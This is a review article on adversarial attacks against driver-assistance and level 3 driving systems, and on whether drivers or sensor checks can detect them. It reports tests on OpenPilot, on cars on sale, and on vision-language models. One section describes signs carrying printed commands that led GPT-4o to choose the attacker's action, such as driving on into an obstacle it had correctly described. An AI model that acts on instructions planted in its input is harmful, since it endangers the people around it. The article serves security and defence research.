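# Human and automated drivers under adversarial attack at SAE levels 1 to 3: detection, handover and recovery

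## The driver's duties at SAE levels 1, 2 and 3

Driving automation is the hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both, for long stretches of a trip. Most cars with it still need a person in the driver's seat, because the system works only under certain conditions and somebody has to drive outside them. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts such systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive wherever a person can). At levels 1, 2 and 3, the car and the person share the work, and the person steps in when the automation fails. SAE's examples of failure are ordinary, such as a faulty radar sensor or a burst tyre. It is less clear that this arrangement works when somebody causes the failure on purpose.

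Suppose a car is on a motorway with lane centering switched on. This function uses a camera to find the lane and steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of it. Someone has put a patterned patch on the road surface, the software misidentifies the pattern as lane markings, and the car starts to drift left with no warning to the driver.

At levels 1 and 2, the driver must notice the drift and steer back. At level 3, the automated system is responsible for both, and the person may be looking at a phone. That person must act when the car issues a request or has plainly broken down. A car that follows a false lane smoothly and silently may give neither cue.

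### Three questions that set the level

The definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. SAE defines the task of driving in traffic as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. The lower levels differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who is the fallback, the person or system that must make the car safe when the automation can no longer drive.

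| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System does both | System | Person in the driver's seat, who must be ready to take over |

At level 0, the baseline, the driver does everything, even in a car with warning systems and emergency braking. Going from level 1 to level 2 relieves the driver's hands and feet but does not change the duty to watch. SAE calls this duty "supervise", and it requires the driver to monitor the system, correct it when it acts wrongly, and handle every event that it cannot recognise.

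Level 3 replaces supervision with a weaker requirement, which SAE calls receptivity. The person need only be able to turn their attention to a signal when it comes, as people do when they hear a fire alarm they may not have been monitoring. The signal can be a request from the system or an evident failure of the vehicle, with or without a request. For example, if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE expects the person to feel it and intervene. It does not expect them to respond when the glass falls out of a door mirror, because that failure is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving.

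The drift caused by the patch falls between those two examples. It affects the driving, but no part of the car has broken, and the person may feel very little. SAE's nearest level 2 example is a sticking brake that makes the car pull slightly to the left. The driver sees the car leaving its lane and corrects it, because a level 2 driver is watching anyway. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on automated vehicle safety, argued that if the person at level 3 must react to vehicle failures that bring no alarm, they must pay attention much as at level 2, with even less to do. As remedies, it suggested driver monitoring that still works on someone with no driving task, or a system that warns of every possible failure.

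SAE also assigns levels by design intent. The manufacturer decides what the feature is for, and the roles in that design determine the level, regardless of how well anyone performs them. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback. A level therefore defines duties, and evidence of how people behave behind the wheel has to come from other sources.

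### Small differences between sources

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change level several times on one trip. Lane centering alone is level 1. In SAE's public chart (2022), lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control is level 2. So a study of "lane centering" may concern either level, depending on whether adaptive cruise control was also running.

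Emergency braking causes more confusion. The same chart lists it under level 0, but SAE J3016 itself leaves it off the scale, along with lane keeping assistance, because both intervene only for a moment. Either way, a car with only emergency braking is level 0.

Names for the levels also vary. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, calls level 2 "additional driver assistance" in *Levels of Automation*, where SAE has "partial driving automation", and describes the driver's duty at each of levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor." In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) call levels 1 and 2 assisted driving and level 3 automated driving. Carmakers and analysts use "level 2+" for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. One of the people behind J3016 rejected that label in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) because there are no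 levels in between, so a hands-free car whose driver must watch the road is level 2.

### The functions involved

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed but does not respond to traffic, which is why SAE classifies it as level 0. The driver must compensate for ACC's limits. In one of SAE's examples, ACC fails to keep its distance in a curve, and the driver notices and brakes.

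Lane centering detects the car's position between the lane boundaries and steers to keep it centered. Lane keeping assistance, which people often confuse with it, only steers the car back occasionally. Fernández Llorca and colleagues divide automated driving into layers, including perception (working out what is around the car), planning (choosing a path) and control (steering, accelerating and braking). In the patch example, the error enters at perception, and planning and control then work correctly from wrong information about the road.

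Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car by itself when a collision is imminent. A car at any level may have it, but at levels 1 and 2 it does not reduce the driver's duties. At level 3, avoiding crashes is one of the automated system's functions.

Driver monitoring checks whether the person is doing what the level requires, for example by tracking their gaze. SAE considers monitoring useful mainly at levels 2 and 3, because it has seen no significant misuse of level 1 features in the field. Some level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising.

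A takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. At level 3 the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At level 1 the driver doesn't get this time. In SAE's level 1 example, when a camera fails, the steering function shows a message and switches itself off at the same time, so the driver has to steer immediately.

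If nobody responds to a request to take over at level 3, the car may carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is automated and usually ends in a controlled stop. The term covers two responses that SAE treats separately. Some level 3 systems can bring the car to a stable stop themselves when conditions allow, such as when the hard shoulder is free, though only level 4 guarantees this. The vehicle may also have a cruder backup that stops it in its path if the person ignores a request for too long. Both responses begin only after some part of the car has detected a problem.

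### What is on sale in 2026

According to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), almost every assisted-driving system on sale in February was level 2. This included Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which can handle city streets but requires the driver to watch the road. Ford, GM and Rivian are extending their hands-free motorway systems to more models, and BMW sells one that works at up to 130 km/h. Ford says its BlueCruise system has covered more than a billion miles in 18 countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

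The level 3 market has been shrinking. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) described two systems on the market in April, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot, both sold in very limited numbers and mostly confined to German roads. They cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. UN Regulation 157 now permits level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country must first write it into national law, and few have. BMW was dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. By November, the German trade magazine Autohaus was reporting in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that both companies had left level 3 for the time being.

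Mercedes was the only carmaker to have introduced level 3 in the United States, and it has halted that programme. NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle now for sale in the country requires the driver's full attention at all times. Ford has announced an eyes-off level 3 system for 2028, and GM's will start on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. In China, Volkswagen has a permit to test level 3 cars in the city of Hefei and hopes to deliver them in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. S&P Global reports that China forbids hands-free driving at both level 2 and level 3.

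Cost explains much of the retreat from level 3, since a level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about double the figure for level 2. Liability also passes to the manufacturer at level 3. TimesLIVE cites executives and industry experts who think that passing control between car and driver is unworkable or unsafe, even without an attacker. For now, someone who encounters a manipulated road with the automation on is far more likely to be supervising a level 2 car than letting a level 3 car drive unsupervised.

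### What counts as an attack

An adversarial manipulation, or attack, is a deliberate change to the road scene, the sensor data or the control commands, made to cause incorrect driving. The patch changes the road scene. An intruder on the car's internal network could instead alter the camera images before they reach the software, or the steering command after the software sends it.

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, use two machine-learning terms that recur in this field. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained system so that the system misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the system. Poisoning happens long before the drive and falls outside the definition above. Marchiori and colleagues also exclude it, arguing that carmakers will have to build and check their own training data.

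The same leftward drift could have other causes. A camera might fail, which is an accidental fault that the car has some chance of diagnosing because a component has stopped working properly. Or the lane markings might be too worn for the system to follow even though every part works, which is a natural limit of the system. SAE describes a level 3 car that uses its map and the vehicle ahead to bridge a short gap in the markings, then issues a request to intervene if the gap goes on too long. In an attack, the hardware also works, but somebody has chosen the false input and often the place. An adversarial patch can make the system detect, with high confidence, a lane that does not exist.

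Some attacks deceive the driver as well as the car. If someone moves the cones at a roadworks or puts up a convincing false diversion sign, a takeover hands the car to a person who believes the same falsehood. Altered signs can also deceive the driver, but some are misread only by the camera system. The case for relying on the driver depends on the driver correctly reading what the car misreads.

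### The driver as a safeguard

Marchiori and colleagues make that case in a short form. They are discussing level 3, and they assume an attacker who cannot see inside the carmaker's software. Such an attacker has to work crudely, so attempts are "easier to detect, and consequently, human drivers can take over." With unlimited knowledge of the system, they concede, an attacker could escape detection. They also expect difficulties at the handover itself. Theirs is a work-in-progress paper that reasons from a review of fourteen published attacks, and it contains no test of drivers. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

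1. The driver or the car detects that something is wrong.
2. The driver gains control before harm occurs.
3. What the driver or the car then does makes the car safe again.

The first premise can be met without anyone recognising an attack as an attack. A driver who thinks "the car's wandering again" and takes the wheel has met it. At levels 1 and 2, it depends mainly on the driver seeing that something is wrong. At level 3, it depends mainly on the car's ability to judge its own driving. When that judgement fails, the automation keeps driving wrongly and gives no warning, which is called a silent failure.

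The second premise is that noticing the problem and taking control must together take less than the time to harm, which runs from the car's first wrong movement to the moment it leaves its lane or hits something. A late takeover request therefore leaves the driver less time to respond.

Recovery is easy to overlook, but a driver who has taken the wheel can still steer too hard or brake in front of a lorry.

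The driver saves the car only if detection, gaining control and recovery all succeed on the same occasion. The chance of this is the chance of detection, times the chance of gaining control in time given detection, times the chance of a safe recovery given both. If each were 90 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the driver would save the car about 73 times in 100. The three are also linked, because a driver who notices the drift a second later has a second less to take the wheel and begins the recovery from further out of the lane.

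## How manipulated roads, signs and signals change what the car does

The time a driver has to rescue an attacked car depends mostly on what the car does wrong. A car in the middle of a motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, so a steering error can put it on the lane line in about a second. A car that wrongly speeds up has to close the gap to the vehicle ahead, which usually takes longer. A misread sign may change only a symbol on the dashboard.

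Most of the timing evidence comes from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's level 2 system, which owners install in their own cars. It combines lane centering with ACC. Researchers can study it closely because its code is public, while the large carmakers keep theirs secret.

### From a false image to a wrong movement

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how lane centering turns camera images into steering. A neural network, which is software trained on examples, finds the lane lines, and a controller calculates the steering angle from them. The car then turns its wheels, but by no more than 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second on the cars the paper describes.

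Because of that limit, one false image barely moves the car. Even if the software commands a sharp swerve, the steering can change by only 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives, which at 45 mph (72 km/h) moves the car about 0.3 millimetres sideways. An attack therefore has to work on many images in a row, while the car's movement keeps changing the view. Once the car has turned left, for example, the camera shows more of the road to the left, and the false pattern must still work from there.

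ACC follows a similar sequence, except that the software estimates the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. If it overestimates the distance by 15 metres, the gap appears large enough to accelerate, so the planner speeds the car up.

### A dirty patch on the road

At a security conference in 2021, Sato and colleagues presented patches designed to resemble stained road repairs. The real lane markings stay visible, so a person sees an ordinary lane with a dirty surface, but the network outputs a lane that bends to one side.

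The researchers took 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from motorways and half from local roads, added a patch to the images digitally and calculated where OpenPilot would have steered. They used each clip for one attack to the left and one to the right, giving 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. To do so, the car had to move sideways by half the difference between the lane's width and its own, which is 0.735 metres on a motorway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

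The least noticeable patches succeeded in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, and two versions that were easier to notice succeeded in all of them. The car reached the line in about 0.9 seconds on average.

The 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues use as an average driver's reaction time comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it. It is a rough estimate here, because the handbook figure is for braking in an ordinary car. They apply it to steering because a driver using lane centering isn't actively steering, much as an ordinary driver isn't actively braking. They think real reactions would be slower, since people come to rely on the automation. A driver with both hands on the wheel might be quicker. Even so, someone who perceived the drift instantly and needed only the 0.75 seconds to act would have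 about 0.15 seconds left before the car touched the line. On an empty road, the driver might still steer back after that without crashing.

Sato and colleagues never drove a real car over a real patch. They had no private test track, so they tested the links of the chain separately:

- They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software called for 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the predicted 23.4. Without the patch it called for 0.9 degrees to the right.
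- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions.
- They drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 28 mph (45 km/h) past cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane, and fed false lane data straight into the software. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

In that last test, the Camry's emergency braking never intervened, and its collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same corrupted lane detection as the steering.

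This is good evidence that the OpenPilot of 2020 was vulnerable, but much weaker evidence about other cars. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane-detection network worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average. In the best-known test on a large carmaker's system, in 2019, the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane, but on a stretch of road without lane markings. When Sato and colleagues drew false white lines on marked roads, the shortest ones fooled OpenPilot in only 2.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 66 per cent for a dirty patch of the same length.

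### Making the vehicle ahead seem further away

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, which they presented in 2025. Their attack changes the camera images inside the car before the network processes them. It alters only a small area around the vehicle ahead, so faintly that people can hardly see the change on a screen. The road itself is unchanged, so a driver looking through the windscreen can't see the change at all.

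The attacker needs access to the car's software or internal network, which is much harder to get than access to a piece of road. But the researchers argue that malicious code in a software update could reach a whole fleet.

In the simulations, a car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) behind a slower vehicle that held its speed, slowed down or sped up. With no simulated driver or emergency braking, all 1,000 attacks ended in a collision. The attack starts only when extra speed would be most dangerous. The same image changes made at random moments caused a collision in only 3.5 per cent of runs.

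Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver, AEB and checks on the control commands. The success rate depended on which camera AEB used:

| Emergency braking | Attacks that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Off, or using the altered images | 82.6% |
| On, with its own unaltered camera | 48.7% |

With its own camera, AEB intervened in every run but still failed in nearly half, because the gap had closed so gradually that AEB braked too late.

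The simulated driver notices any anomaly on its list within a hundredth of a second, then always takes 2.5 seconds to act. The list includes a warning from the car, unexpected acceleration, a speed more than 10 per cent above the setting, a gap of less than a car's length and visible changes in the camera picture. The driver's sensitivity to changes in the picture could alone decide the result. When the researchers made the driver sensitive to an average change of 1 per cent in the altered part of the image, the attack's success rate fell to 20.4 per cent, and at 0.5 per cent it fell to zero. No real driver monitors a display that closely while driving, so the 82.6 per cent success rate is more realistic, though it still comes from a rule-based simulation of a driver.

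The researchers also tried the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot. On the road, the attack increased the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by 15.3 metres on average. For the collision test, two small robots pulled a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear fixed to it. The Lexus slowed and followed the dummy at a safe distance without the attack, but drove into it when attacked, although emergency braking was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

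That warning is longer than the Camry's but still shorter than the assumed reaction time. The test is also more complete than the dirty-road patch tests, because the altered images, the wrong distance estimate, the acceleration and the impact all occurred on one moving car.

### False commands to the steering, throttle and brakes

An attacker inside the car's network can also change the commands the software sends out instead of the images it receives. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) simulated this on OpenPilot in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. Their attack waits for a dangerous situation, such as a short, shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead or a car already near the edge of its lane, and then sends commands that make it worse. Every command stays within the limits of OpenPilot's safety checks.

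The attack caused a hazard in 1,201 of 1,440 simulated runs, or 83.4 per cent, and all but four of those hazards came without any alert from the car. A hazard here means that the car left its lane, came too close to the vehicle ahead or braked to a stop for no reason. It became an actual accident in 641 runs. The time from the start of the attack to the hazard varied widely with the kind of command:

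| False command | Runs with a hazard | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 37.5% | 1.33 s |
| Steer right | 100% | 1.39 s |
| Accelerate and steer | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Brake | 96.2% | 2.77 s |
| Brake and steer | 100% | 2.77 s |
| Accelerate | 66.7% | 5.03 s |

False steering left about a quarter as much time as false acceleration. The difference between left and right comes from the simulated road, a left-hand curve with a guardrail close on the right. OpenPilot also kept its lane poorly in this simulator, crossing a lane line about once every two seconds even without an attack, so the steering figures may overstate what would happen on a real road.

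One of OpenPilot's safety rules is that a steering error should take at least one second to carry the car over a lane line. The false steering commands complied with that rule, but the car still crossed the line before a driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react could stop it.

The driver in this simulation brakes 2.5 seconds after an alert, or after a command or speed exceeds a set limit. The driver prevented none of the steering hazards in a cruder version of the attack, which used stronger commands. The driver averted the original hazard in 83.3 per cent of runs with false acceleration. But hard braking created new hazards in 66.7 per cent of them, for example by leaving the car stationary in its lane, and the number of accidents fell by only half.

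The simulated driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs of the subtler attack. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the attack keeps its commands inside the limits and the simulated driver reacts only when something goes outside them. A real person might well feel the car pull towards the guardrail and grab the wheel. This objection does not affect the finding that a driver who notices false steering has little more than a second to respond.

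The simulation left out AEB, which greatly affects how often this kind of attack succeeds. When Zhou and colleagues tested false acceleration commands again in their later ACC study, the attack succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs without AEB and 20.3 per cent with it. False camera images succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs even with AEB on, provided that both systems used the same images. AEB still has accurate information about the road when only the command is false, but a false image can disable AEB along with the cruise control.

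### Altered signs on cars people can buy

There is direct evidence that manipulated signs can fool ordinary production cars. Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, in which a sticker on a sign stops the camera system from recognising it, from appearing attacks, in which the system registers a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions.

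In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results carry over to four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They did not disclose which models they tested, but chose them from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They reproduced the three published hiding attacks that seemed most likely to work and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

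Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked in all three attempts. The success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported against systems the attacker had not seen.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars keep recognised signs in memory. A sign that the camera recognised for a single second was still in memory a minute later, and stayed there until the car drove past the spot. A hiding attack therefore has to work every time the camera might recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If the camera had ten independent chances, for example, an attack that hides the sign nine times in ten would keep it hidden throughout in only 35 per cent of approaches. A false sign recognised one time in ten would enter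 memory in 65 per cent. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their reassuring result does not extend to false signs.

The researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, based on four models. They also judged success by the dashboard display, which in many cars only informs the driver, who can still see the sign. The danger is greater in a car that acts on signs by itself, as some Teslas do. In such a car, the time to harm would depend on the junction and the traffic.

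### Printed words as instructions

Researchers have begun to use vision-language models, which take in images and text together and answer in text, to decide what a car should do. This gives attackers another way to influence the car. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested these models with signs that had commands printed on them.

The test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about the road and then asks it for an action, such as braking or turning left. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8 per cent of trials. On road images not used to design the signs, the figure was 81.9 per cent, against 2.1 per cent with no sign. The open model InternVL gave the attacker's action in 51.3 per cent of cases with a sign, but also in 33.1 per cent without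 one, so much of its apparent vulnerability to the signs was ordinary error.

The team also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot vehicle whose way was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4.3 per cent of trials without a sign, 87.8 per cent with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with the sign to one side. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. These rates measure the models' decisions on photographs from the robot's camera, not collisions.

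In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation correctly described the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, but the model still told the robot to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe. Unlike the patch attack, which makes the software misread the road, this attack led to a wrong decision even though the model had read the scene correctly, so better cameras or an extra sensor would not necessarily help. A person in the car could read the same sign and ignore it, but might not understand the signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English that also worked on the model.

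Burbano and colleagues did not test any production cars. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024, and a carmaker could train its own system to treat roadside text differently.

### How close the evidence comes to the public road

Fernández Llorca and colleagues offer a scale for judging such results, with four degrees of concreteness. At degree I, researchers show a weakness in a type of algorithm on a task unrelated to driving, such as recognising faces. At degree II the task is relevant to driving, such as classifying signs. Degree III requires a demonstration on a vehicle or a similar testbed under safe conditions, and degree IV a case that affected a car on the road. Their definitions give these grades:

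| Attack | Test closest to real driving | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-road patch | Real car with false lane data; printed patch only in miniature | III, in separate pieces |
| Altered images for ACC | Real car hits a dummy car | III |
| False control commands | Simulation | II |
| Altered signs | Cars on sale, in a car park | III, for one car of four |
| Printed text | Small robot vehicle | III |

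The grade for control commands is approximate, because the scale covers attacks on AI components and this attack bypasses them. Degree III is also very broad, since it includes tests on both a toy-sized robot and a production car running the carmaker's own software. Of the attacks in the table, only altered signs have been tested on such a car. The tests on full-sized cars all involved driver assistance, so they don't directly measure how a level 3 system would behave.

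None of these studies reaches degree IV. In their 2024 review, Fernández Llorca and colleagues list a few real incidents at or near that degree, including a Tesla's collision with a truck, but think they were probably not malicious. They write that people generally assume the same of real incidents with vision systems. The review therefore contains no confirmed malicious attack of this kind on a public road. They add that conventional hacking seems to be more common in practice than attacks on the AI itself, so anyone wanting to interfere with a car may have easier ways to do it.

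The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack would be hard to identify. Police usually record the damage, the scene and what witnesses say. To find out what the software detected, investigators need data that may be proprietary and training that few of them have. If somebody removed a patch before the police arrived, the crash could look like an ordinary lane-centering error.

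## Whether the driver or the car can detect an attack

Nobody can correct an attacked car until the driver or the car's own software picks up that something is wrong. A driver approaching the dirty-road patch could notice four separate things:

- There is an odd patch on the road.
- The patch could mislead the lane centering.
- The car is steering out of its lane.
- Somebody put the patch there on purpose.

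Of these senses of "detectable", only foreseeing the danger and noticing the wrong steering help the driver in time. Seeing the patch alone gives no reason to act, because roads are full of stains and repairs. A driver who realises that the patch could mislead the car can take the wheel before reaching it. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a patch 60 metres ahead is three seconds away. A driver who waits for the car to swerve has much less time, since the car in Sato and colleagues' simulations reached the lane line about 0.9 seconds after the attack began to work. Recognising a malicious cause matters to the police and to the next driver, but the driver can do that afterwards.

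Knowing that attacks happen may still make a driver quicker to suspect the vehicle. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response to an Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattack* reports an on-road study in which 50 drivers of a heavy vehicle faced an attack on its instrument panel. Drivers with no warning took 30.3 seconds on average to react, compared with 16.1 seconds for those who were warned and 7.5 seconds for those who were also told what to do. The study did not involve driving automation, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly a driver would react in a car that is already leaving its lane.

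### What people notice in pictures and videos

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners online. They showed each person images of a clean stop sign, the same sign with an adversarial pattern, a clean local road and the same road with a dirty patch. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how clearly they could make out the sign or the lane lines, whether a car's AI would recognise them, and whether a human or an AI would drive safely there. Nobody told them that some images showed attacks.

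Participants rated the altered images lower than the clean ones, so they did see a difference. They also rated the AI below human drivers overall. This gap appeared for both clean images and the altered stop sign, but not for the dirty road patch. With the patch, they expected the AI to make out the lane lines about as well as they did themselves, although such patches had almost always fooled OpenPilot in Sato and colleagues' tests. The AI's average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale even for the altered images.

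Each participant then watched one of two videos of simulated driving, about 11 seconds long. In the dirty-road video, the car swerves left and hits an oncoming truck. In the other, it overshoots the altered stop sign, but nothing else happens.

Of the 43 people who watched the crash, 28 attributed it to some error or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several took the patch for ice, and one wrote that it "could have been a patch of black ice".

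Most of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video missed the violation. When they described the video, 54 said that the car stopped at the sign. Only 13 said that the AI failed to stop or that a person stepped in, and some of those must also be among the 54. When Zhang and colleagues asked what information would help a driver take over, 25 of the 57 gave answers suggesting that they didn't see why anyone would need to. Human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that the viewers may not have seen it as a failure.

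On average, neither group thought that the video showed an attack. The stop-sign viewers were slightly more suspicious, even though they had seen the less harmful event. The two attacks therefore come out differently on the four meanings of detection:

| What participants did | Dirty-road patch | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a difference in the object | Yes | Yes |
| Foresaw trouble for the automation | Hardly | To some extent |
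| Noticed the wrong driving | Yes, in a video that ended in a crash | Mostly not |
| Recognised a malicious cause | Mostly not | Mostly not; three of 57 mentioned a tampered sign |

A false image fed to adaptive cruise control inside the car would score even lower, because the driver's only clue is that the car speeds up when it should not.

### "If I can read it, so can the car"

Two other surveys suggest why people do not foresee the danger. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, showed students a normal stop sign and one covered with a multicoloured pattern, made by a method that had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to zero. On a five-point scale, the 205 students in the analysis rated their own ability to recognise the normal sign at 4.96 and the altered sign at 4.92. They rated the AI's ability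 at 4.50 and 4.15. They expected the pattern to make recognition harder for the AI, but still thought the AI would probably recognise the sign.

The more people trusted AI in driving, the higher they rated its ability to read the altered sign. People who said they understood AI did not rate this ability lower than others did.

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, repeated the exercise with 11 types of road sign and 166 participants recruited online. Each sign appeared in four versions: the original, one with noise that people can hardly see, one with a visible pattern, and one with the pixels scrambled. Averaged over people's ratings of themselves and of the AI, the scores on a seven-point scale were:

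| Version of the sign | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Barely visible noise | 6.16 |
| Visible pattern | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Participants were no warier of the visible pattern than of the hidden noise, though the researchers had expected them to be. They doubted the AI only when they could not read the sign themselves. This fits the suggestion by Garcia and colleagues, in the stop-sign study, that people may rate an AI much as they would rate another person. Judging a human driver by whether the sign is readable is reasonable, but judging an AI that way fails for the images an attacker would choose.

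Participants also gave both themselves and the AI higher ratings for signs they considered more important to safety. They may simply have been more familiar with stop signs than with roundabout signs. An image classifier has no built-in ranking of signs by importance, so participants would be wrong to believe that the software gives important signs priority.

How much people overestimate the AI depends on which system their expectations are compared with. The zero per cent accuracy comes from research classifiers, but such attacks almost always failed on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested. A driver who expects a 2024 car to read a stop sign with stickers on it will therefore usually be right. The surveys are better evidence that people do not know this weakness exists than that they misjudge their own cars.

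### What a survey cannot measure

None of these studies measured how long people took to notice that something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed people the whole video, including the crash, before asking whether they would take over. By then almost anyone would say yes. Their answers don't show whether they would have chosen to take over in the first half-second of the swerve, which is what matters on the road.

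Drivers could be worse or better at detecting an attack on a real drive than in a survey. They should be worse because survey participants could look at a still image for as long as they liked and were already paying attention to the lane lines, whereas a driver passes a patch in a few seconds and may be looking at the mirrors. But a driver also feels the car pull sideways and may have a hand on the wheel, which could reveal an error sooner than any video.

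The dirty-road survey also mixed up levels 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues designed it around level 3 but told participants to imagine that they had to supervise the car, which drivers must do at level 2. At level 3, the driver might not have been watching at all. Two smaller weaknesses are that the clean and dirty road images differed in more than the patch, and that six of the 43 people who watched the crash got the truck's colour wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept those six because their written answers made sense.

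Garcia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no study that had measured whether people can detect such manipulations in realistic driving. Looking beyond cars, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They used keywords and an automated measure of similarity to narrow the list before reading, so they may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be about 1 per cent of the list. Researchers have started to put drivers in simulators. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports preliminary level 3 results in which the benefit of explanations from the car seemed to depend on the type of attack.

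### Comparing one sensor with another

The car could detect attacks better than the driver, since software can check every image, while a driver can get bored. Existing car warnings were not designed to detect attacks, and in the tests on OpenPilot they mostly did not trigger or came too late.

One way to detect an attack is to compare two sources of information. If the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 45 metres and the radar puts it at 30, at least one of them is wrong. This works only for what both sensors can detect. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), only the camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of traffic lights, so comparing it with radar cannot expose a false lane or a missing stop sign. But a level 3 car with a detailed map can compare the lane with the map, as long as the map is up to date and the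 car can locate itself to within a fraction of a lane.

The detector in that paper compares two vision models that look at the same image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. An attack designed to fool one model may not affect the other, and then the two disagree. This method needs no extra sensor and no training on examples of attacks. Its weakness is that similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane-detection network often worked on others too, so two such versions could agree on the same wrong lane, and the check would miss the attack.

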